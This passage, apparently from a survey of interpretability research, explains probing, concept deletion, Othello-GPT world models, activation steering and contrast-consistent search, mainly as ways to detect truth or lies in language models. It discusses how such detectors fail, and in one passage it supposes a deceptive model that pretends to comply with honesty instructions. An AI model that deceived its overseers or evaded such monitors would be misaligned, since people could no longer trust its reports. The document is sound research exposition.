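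Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags hurt BERT's predictions of some words far more than others. Its accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions from context fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "final" in place of "a". Knowing the part of speech leaves few candidates for a hidden conjunction but thousands for a noun.

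The evidence that BERT uses dependencies to predict words was weak. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 directions, even random ones, nearly destroyed word prediction. When the words to be predicted were hidden from BERT, deleting dependency information and deleting random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%.

The experiment is also relevant to the claim by Tenney and colleagues that BERT handles parts of speech in early layers. When the words were visible, deleting part-of-speech information did the most harm in layer 11 of 12, even though probes could read it well from every layer. When the words were hidden, layers 3 and 12 were among the most important. Tenney and colleagues had studied the larger BERT, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they show that a property may not matter most in the layer where a probe reads it best.

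Later layers can recover a property that was deleted from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it if the words were visible. So if a deletion does no harm, the network may never have used the property, or it may have rebuilt it afterwards.

### More precise deletion

Iterative deletion relies on the probe to identify the right directions. In the toy network, a and b predict the label equally well, so training a probe on both does not favor the number the network uses. The same problem arises with features that are only correlated with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test that made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the intended concept. The trained probe still gave weight to other features, so deleting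 its direction would have partly deleted those features too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments and compared iterative deletion with two methods that delete fewer directions. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activation of all other labels to the average activation of that label. It therefore needs 45 directions for the 45 tags, while iterative deletion needed 765 in their experiment. LEACE deletes the same number of directions as mean projection, and there is a proof that no linear probe can recover the property from the data LEACE was fitted to.

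Starting from 94.1%, word prediction fell to these levels:

| Method | Dependencies | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative deletion | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Same number of random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Same number of random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Same number of random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

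Iterative deletion did less damage than random deletion for both dependencies and the 45 tags, so by the test's rule there was no evidence that BERT used either property. The original study had found a large difference for the 45 tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the probes' random initialization, which affects how many rounds the procedure needs.

The more precise methods support the original conclusion more clearly, but the effect is much smaller. Random deletion now has almost no effect, while deleting the 45 tags still lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 percentage points, compared with 82 in the original study. The true effect may be different, because all three methods target information that a linear probe can read, and BERT's last step may be able to use some that remains in another form. The results also come from single runs. Still, they are among the best evidence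 from the grammar experiments that a network needs what a probe reads.

### The board in Othello-GPT

Grammar is poorly suited to such tests because linguists disagree about it and its properties are hard to separate. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, where the correct description of a position is beyond dispute. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player turns over any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own, and every move must turn over at least one disc.

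Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model, to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The model never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because a new model trained without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

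Keeping track of the board would help a network predict legal moves. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained model. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the network's best layer, but still at least 25% of the time on the untrained model. This comparison, introduced in the previous section, showed unusually clearly that the probe's hidden layer alone could not have worked out the board.

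Li and colleagues then chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. Changing one layer was not enough, because the next layer could restore the original disc from information about earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth or fifth onwards. The altered board had a different set of legal moves. They counted how many of the model's top predictions were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits.

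They also edited the activations to represent boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The model's predictions then averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit. The model could not have seen these positions in training, so it cannot have been recalling moves that had followed them. It apparently applied something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its activations represented.

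### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation after changing the probes' labels. Their probes classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy on the same model, compared with 75% for linear probes for black and white.

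The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Yours |
| White | Yours | Mine |

If activations vary along a direction from "yours" to "mine", that direction points towards black on one turn and towards white on the next. A linear probe for black does badly because its weights are the same on every turn. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour by combining the position along that direction with whose turn it is.

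The discovery made intervention simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activation,

h′ = h + αd

where d is the direction and α its strength. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. They could also "erase" a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Othello-GPT gives some support to the fourth assumption, that properties have a simple form. The network represented the board linearly, but researchers who looked for it using labels natural to humans concluded otherwise. A safety researcher who fails to find a direction for deception may likewise have chosen the wrong labels, and there is no rulebook for a language model that would help them guess better ones.

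Later work suggests that the result extends beyond one small model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labels. The features were very similar across models. These findings support the claim that training creates a record of the board more directly than they support any claim about how a model uses that record.

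Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer of their model than the correct board. This became more common towards the end. The board should appear first if the model uses it to work out the moves. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full position. Yet editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The internal board can evidently control the predicted moves even where the model may often compute them another way.

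### From contrasting prompts to steering

Adding a direction to change a model's behaviour is now called steering. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to the word-vector arithmetic that Burns also cited. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), which Belinkov criticised for neglecting earlier work, Zou and colleagues turned steering into a general programme for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty, emotion and power-seeking in language models.

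Suppose the concept is honesty. The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the concept. One tells the model to act as an honest person and the other to act as a dishonest person, and both continue with the same statement.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at chosen layers and tokens.
3. Subtract one activation in each pair from the other. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic of the statement, should largely cancel out.
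4. Find the direction that the differences have in common. Zou and colleagues mainly used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most. A simpler method takes the average difference.
5. Use the direction d to read new text, by computing d·h, or to steer the model, by adding αd to its activations while it writes.

In an invented example with three pairs of activations, each made of two numbers, the honest prompts give (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 4), and the dishonest ones give (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 3). Subtracting the dishonest activations from the honest ones gives (2, 0), (2, −1) and (2, 1), which average to (2, 0). The first number is 2 higher for the honest prompt in every pair, while the differences in the second average to zero. To make the model more honest, we would add some multiple of (2, 0) to its activations.

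The weak point is the first step, because the procedure finds whatever the honest prompts share and the dishonest ones lack. That could be honesty, but it could also be the word "honest", a cooperative tone, or the difference between playing a villain and playing oneself, and the subtraction doesn't separate these possibilities.

Inference-time intervention takes its direction from labelled answers instead of contrasting instructions. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), a group that overlapped with the one behind Othello-GPT, described it in a paper named after the method. They worked with LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In each layer, several units called attention heads collect information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected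 the heads whose probes did best. While the model wrote an answer, they shifted the output of each selected head at every token:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength of the intervention. Scaling by σ keeps the change in proportion to each head's normal variation.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger interventions made answers more truthful but less helpful. The direction may represent truth, or it may represent a tendency to doubt popular beliefs, which would also raise the score on a test full of popular misconceptions. Later researchers intervened on truth directions with more careful controls, and AI developers have since used steering when they examine models before release.

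### What a successful intervention establishes

Giulianelli and colleagues showed that changing a network's activations along a direction can change its behaviour. Elazar and colleagues tried to show that the behaviour requires the information a probe reads. Neither result establishes that the network normally uses that information in the way the researchers describe, although readers often interpret the results that way.

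Zou and colleagues distinguished several kinds of evidence. Manipulation tests whether changing an activity changes behaviour, termination tests whether removing it impairs behaviour, and recovery tests whether restoring it afterwards brings the behaviour back. Termination closely resembles amnesic probing, and recovery closely resembles that method's control, in which the labels are returned.

But even a direction that passes such tests can mislead. Add a third number, c, to the toy network, and let the network compute

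score for "are" = a + 0·b + 2c

In normal operation c is always 0, so the network's verb still depends on a alone. A plural subject gives the activation (1, 1, 0) and a singular one gives (−1, −1, 0). A probe along the direction that combines b and c equally adds the two values and gets the subject's number right every time.

To make a plural subject look singular along this direction, we lower b + c from 1 to −1. Moving both numbers by the same amount gives (1, 0, −1), and the score changes from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, so the network switches to "is". If we delete the direction instead, the activation becomes (1, 0.5, −0.5), the score falls to 0, and the network can no longer choose. The network never used this direction, even though it predicts the property, edits along it change the behaviour, and deleting it destroys the behaviour. The direction predicts the property because it includes the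 copy b, and the edits affect the behaviour because they change c, which is otherwise zero.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this problem an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, which gives an example of the same form and reports cases in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition was too broad, since it could also cover explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the reported cases partly to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The dispute is about how often the problem occurs and what should count as an illusion, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the toy network.

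In the toy network, testing the parts separately reveals the mistake. Changing b alone does nothing, and c never varies in ordinary use. Researchers can also check whether an edited activation resembles any that the network produces by itself. The activation (1, 0, −1) does not. The edits to Othello-GPT are less vulnerable to this mistake, because the model responded with the right set of legal moves for each altered board, and an accidental disturbance would be unlikely to cause that across a thousand cases.

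Stronger evidence comes from tracing how a network produces a direction. A square in Othello is empty until somebody plays there, and the moves are the model's only input. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the attention heads in the first layer add to an activation when a square has been played, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. This connects the direction to the model's parameters as well as to its behaviour under edits. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a stricter recent definition, under which a mechanistic explanation has to follow the whole causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field does not meet it.

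Safety applications differ in how much intervention evidence they need. Using a probe to detect lies requires none. Steering a model away from lies requires only evidence that intervening on the probe's direction can change the model's behaviour. A claim about latent knowledge requires evidence that the network uses that direction in normal operation, which is the hardest to get.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

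If researchers have found the internal variable for a concept, one might expect changing that variable to control the model better than prompting does. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared the two approaches for hundreds of concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google language model. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a failure on any of the three lowered the overall score.

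Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with directions did worse, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive with the leading methods. But simple directions, such as the difference between two average activations, did best on a separate test of detecting whether a concept was present in a text.

A direction that works well for detection can therefore work poorly for control, even if the model uses it. A prompt can change many parts of the computation together, while steering usually pushes along one direction by a fixed amount, whatever the sentence. Other parts of the network may compensate for a weak push, as the next layer did when Li and colleagues edited a single layer of Othello-GPT. If the push is too strong, the activations no longer resemble any the model normally produces, and the text deteriorates.

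Steering that works on average can also fail on individual prompts. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that the same direction could have very different effects on different prompts, and that for some behaviours it had the opposite of the intended effect on many of them. Part of the effect came from irrelevant patterns, such as a preference for one answer position in the multiple-choice questions used to derive the direction. A developer who steers a model towards honesty and sees the average improve would still need to check whether the model has become less honest on some requests.

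Unlike prompting, steering does not depend on the model's willingness to follow instructions. This matters because a deceptive model could recognise an instruction to be honest and pretend to comply. But steering would help only if the direction controlled the model's honesty and not just its honest-sounding style. The comparison in *AxBench* cannot test this, because a judge who sees only the text can tell whether a concept appears in it but not whether the model is being honest.

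## Experiments that look for truth inside language models

A probe meant to detect truth in a language model may instead detect what most people would say, or what the surrounding text presents as true. On settled facts, all three usually coincide. Some researchers have looked for truth without labels, relying on logic instead. Others have trained probes on statements that anyone can check.

### Contrast-consistent search

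*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method behind the safety plan that Burns described separately. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One must be true and the other false, and nobody has to label which is which. The researchers run the model on both statements and record its activation at the last token of each.

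The two activations differ in a way that has nothing to do with truth, because one follows "Yes" and the other "No". To remove this difference, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtract the average from each of them. They do the same for the "No" statements. Suppose that activations had two numbers, the first set by the last word and the second by truth:

| Statement | Before | After |
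|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

After this step, called normalisation, only truth still varies. CCS then trains a linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), on the normalised activations. Without labels, training has to reduce a different kind of error. If x⁺ is the "Yes" statement and x⁻ the "No" statement, the loss for one question is

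[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of the two statements should have a probability near zero. If the probe gives p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe could easily satisfy either term alone, as other cases show:

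| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first case this gives 0.85, so the answer is yes.

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. A probe that rates every false statement 1 and every true statement 0 is perfectly consistent and confident, so the loss cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the one that scored better, so no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to decide without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and whichever group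 the probe puts that statement in must be the false one. They did not try this, but *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) later used conjunctions to remove the need for labels.

### What the first results showed

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. As a baseline they used the models' own answers, taking whichever answer a model gave the higher probability. This is known as zero-shot prompting. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the researchers also adjusted the cut-off until each answer came up half the time. As an upper reference point, they trained a logistic regression on the correct labels. The accuracies in percent were:

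| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, adjusted | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, CCS scored 77.6% and zero-shot prompting 90.5%. Most of the average gain of four points came from T5. The average gain on the other four models was just under two points. Accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt under CCS as under zero-shot prompting.

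A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others, even when the possible answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "positive" and "negative". A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. CCS had therefore found something that was not specific to one dataset. But most of the datasets consisted of questions that people answer easily, such as whether a review is favourable, what a news article is about, or which ending suits a story. On such questions the true answer is usually also the one people would give, so high accuracy does not show which of the two a probe detects.

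The researchers tried to separate truth from what the text presents as true. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, even if it internally represents the right ones. On UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

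This result is weaker than it looks. The absurd answers generally had little effect on the other models' accuracy, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even improved. Burns and colleagues also report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. CCS kept its accuracy on UnifiedQA's encoder, but on the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as that of the model's own answers.

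Another test gives better evidence that CCS does more than recover a model's answers. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words. They gave it product reviews with no words hidden, so its output at the last token should have contained little information about the review. Zero-shot prompting, which used this output, was 71.6% accurate, while CCS, which used the activations, was 93.7% accurate. CCS had found information that the output did not express well, though this information was only about whether a customer liked a product.

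### Random probes and repeated searches

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, repeated the experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. He confirmed that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each. He also tested untrained probes with random weights, a control missing from the original study. When the output counted as "true" was whichever gave the higher accuracy, these random probes were surprisingly accurate, and CCS did not beat them by a wide margin.

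Roger then ran CCS twenty times, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. For a probe trained on all the UnifiedQA datasets, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Burns had hoped that one to three more bits of information would be enough to pick out the right feature. Roger estimated that at least twenty bits would be needed, because combinations of the directions also tended to work.

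However, Roger also found that when he deleted the single direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and the labelled probe fell to about 50%. The twenty directions may therefore each capture part of the same difference between true and false statements, rather than competing versions of truth. The choice of direction would still matter on unfamiliar questions, where they could give different answers.

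The probes also often failed to satisfy the rules they were trained on. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.4, which has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. A trained probe might rate both "Yes" and "No" as true but rate the correct one a little higher, which is enough to get the question right. The probes' accuracy therefore can't come entirely from finding a feature that behaves like a probability of truth.

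### Zero loss for any feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy the loss perfectly. Burns and colleagues had based the loss on the assumption that few features besides truth would be consistent under negation.

Let h be 1 if the question has some feature and 0 if it does not. Then take the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its consistency term is

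[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

and its confidence term is

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. For example, h could record whether the question mentions an animal:

| Question | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
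| Is Paris in Spain? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |

This probe answers "yes" for animals and "no" otherwise. Its answers are consistent and its loss is perfect, but half the answers are wrong. In a second proof, Farquhar and colleagues showed that one can alter any existing probe to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss.

The proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could compute those functions from a real model's activations, or that training would find them. If a model represented truth prominently and hardly represented animals, CCS might still find truth. But its success would then depend on which features happen to be prominent in the model, and the logical argument for the method would no longer support it.

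### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues planted distractions in prompts to find out which features CCS picks in practice. They mainly tested Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but also two versions of T5. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They ran principal component analysis and a standard method for sorting data into two clusters, as well as CCS.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a verdict of "positive" or "negative". The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. The added word should not affect what a model knows about a review, but on Chinchilla the accuracy of all three methods at judging the reviews fell to about 50%. Principal component analysis and clustering instead separated the prompts by the added word. CCS gave different results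 from different starting points, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly.

The next experiment was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers had chosen that opinion at random. The three methods that don't use labels, including CCS, mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so Chinchilla's activations did contain the right answer, but the other methods detected something more prominent. In this setting, CCS failed to distinguish what is true from what the text presents as true.

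Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected something simpler than Alice's belief. Alice's opinion and the final verdict in the prompt each contained the word "positive" or "negative". A probe that detected only whether the two words matched would have produced the same results.

In a third experiment, Alice's task was to name the topic of short texts. According to the examples in the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, but the prompt did not state her opinion of the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Principal component analysis and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

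TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, comes closer to separating truth from what people would say. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt but improved when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not they were addressed to a fictional professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a detector of the model's knowledge. One could reply that the instructions cause the model to work out the truth in the first place. Burns and colleagues had already noted that CCS requires a model to actively evaluate the statement, and that they did not know when models do this. Even if that reply is right, a user who doesn't know the answers could not tell which prompt to trust.

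CCS did not fail in every experiment. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant to added words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes followed it. The same model answered correctly about companies despite Alice's views, though later researchers could not reproduce the company result on three other models. The two studies' results are not directly comparable, because Farquhar and colleagues counted all 50 starting points, while Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. These caveats affect estimates of how often CCS is distracted, but they do not affect the proofs.

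### What the contrast pairs contribute

If the loss does not single out truth, something else must explain why CCS worked on ordinary prompts. Scott Emmons pointed to the paired statements. They are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most of what is unrelated to truth. Burns and colleagues had already applied principal component analysis to these differences, without the CCS loss, and got an average accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

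The agreement has a mathematical explanation, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) set out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Let X be the position of a normalised "Yes" activation along some direction, and Y the position of the matching "No" activation. Normalisation makes the averages of X and Y zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

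where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last makes the variance larger when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Principal component analysis looks for the direction with the largest variance, so it rewards roughly the same things as the CCS loss. But it also shows why neither method is specific to truth, because any large difference that reverses within each pair will do.

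The normalisation step also assumes a mix of "yes" and "no" answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues tested only datasets with equal numbers of each. If the earlier toy example included only questions whose answer is yes, such as "Are cats mammals?" and "Are dogs mammals?", every "Yes" activation would be (3, 1), and subtracting their average would leave (0, 0). The same would happen to the "No" activations, so normalisation would remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word.

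Real datasets are less extreme, and CCS worked surprisingly well with some imbalance. Its accuracy declined considerably once the split reached about 20 to 80 on film reviews, and about 10 to 90 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Questions about danger could easily be less balanced than that. If a developer asked whether each of a thousand plans would be catastrophic, the correct answer would hopefully be "no" almost every time, and the developer would need to know the answers before they could balance the dataset.

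### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS by changing the normalisation. They first explained how a word like "Banana" can mislead the probe at all. Both statements in a pair end with the same word, so its effect should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. They suggest that models also represent combinations of features, for example whether "Banana" appears together with "positive". Such a combination does reverse within a pair. With invented values, the statements that give the verdict "positive" might have these features:

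| Review | Added word | Truth | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | 1 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | Banana | −1 | 1 |
| Favourable | Shed | 1 | −1 |
| Unfavourable | Shed | −1 | −1 |

For the verdict "negative", the signs reverse. Both columns average zero over the whole table, so ordinary normalisation removes neither, and CCS will favour whichever is larger. But if we normalise the two banana rows separately, truth still averages zero while the combination averages 1, so subtracting the average removes the combination. The same method works for the shed rows.

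Researchers usually don't know what the distraction is, so Laurito and colleagues use a clustering program to look for it. The program groups the pairs by the average of their two activations. Truth has opposite signs in the two statements, so it should cancel in this average, and the groups should reflect other features, such as the added word. The team then normalises each group separately and trains the probe as usual.

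With random words added to film reviews, the repair raised accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for principal component analysis. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. Laurito and colleagues state that the repair does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates, such as a character's opinions.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) made CCS more dependable by rewriting it as an eigenproblem, a standard type of matrix problem with an exact solution, so that the answer no longer depends on a random starting point. Accuracy was similar to that of the original, but the new version still finds whatever best satisfies the consistency condition.

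Farquhar and colleagues disagreed with Burns's expectation that few features would behave like truth. They argued that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation. They expect the same difficulty for future methods that add more rules of logic, since a coherent person's beliefs obey those rules too.

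A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, later wrote that Burns's work had made a real contribution. The reviewer had expected the method to fail, and credited it with bringing the search for knowledge without labels to a wider audience. But the reviewer no longer considered the original form of CCS especially promising, and attributed most of its success to the pairs. The reviewer also objected that the paper called the method unsupervised but used test labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", and considered Burns's own post more careful than the paper about the method's limits. A commenter added that many people had greatly overrated the results.

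### Probes trained on labelled statements

Other researchers used labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected true and false statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained a small network to classify them using a language model's activations. They tested the network on topics it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by remembering facts about individual cities. Despite the title, the labels recorded whether a statement was true, and the model did not have to lie or even write the statement itself.

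The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who later wrote about standards for belief in language models, tested both this method and CCS in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They reused Azaria and Mitchell's statements and ran the tests on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", did not work on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of Spain". CCS sometimes found features unrelated to truth.

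A probe that fails on statements containing "not" is no use as a lie detector. It might fail because the model doesn't represent the truth of negated statements at all, or because the model represents it along another direction. The probe might also have learned something that matches truth only in affirmative statements, such as whether the names in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do.

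Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that combines these possibilities. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions. One separates true from false in affirmative and negated statements alike, while the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. In a toy version, the first number follows the general direction and the second follows the reversing one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no reason to prefer either number, so suppose it adds them:

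| Statement | True? | Activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | No | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | Yes | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The probe separates the first two statements perfectly but cannot separate the last two. The second number is positive whenever the statement names the country Paris is in, even if the statement is negated. If that number varied more than the first, the probe would therefore label negated statements the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of statement would learn to use only the first number. Bürger and colleagues report that their classifier was 94% accurate on simple true and false statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

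Levinstein and Herrmann were right that existing probes had not isolated truth, but the probes' failure on negation did not mean that no truth direction existed. The result also shows how much a probe depends on its training data. A probe can learn to ignore negation only if someone thinks to include negated statements, and there may be other variations that nobody has included.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark added evidence from interventions. They wrote datasets of simple, unambiguous statements, such as where cities are and what Spanish words mean, and found that probes trained on one dataset often worked on another. They also shifted a model's activations along a probe's direction while the model judged whether statements were true. This could make the model treat false statements as true and vice versa. Directions calculated as the difference between the average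 activations for true and false statements had more effect than directions from logistic regression, though both kinds of probe were similarly accurate.

They also tested whether their probes only measured how likely a piece of text was. They trained other probes on text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word but stated no fact, and these identified truth less well than probes trained on true and false statements. The probes trained on statements therefore measured more than the plausibility of the next word. However, they may still have measured accepted opinion rather than truth. People agree about where cities are, so a direction for "what an informed person would accept" would pass all of these tests, including the interventions.

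A more precise test would need statements on which the model is right and informed people are wrong. TruthfulQA partly meets this requirement, because many people believe the misconceptions in it. But the people who wrote its answers knew better, and presumably so did many writers whose texts are in the model's training data. A probe that detects expert opinion instead of truth would therefore do well on it.

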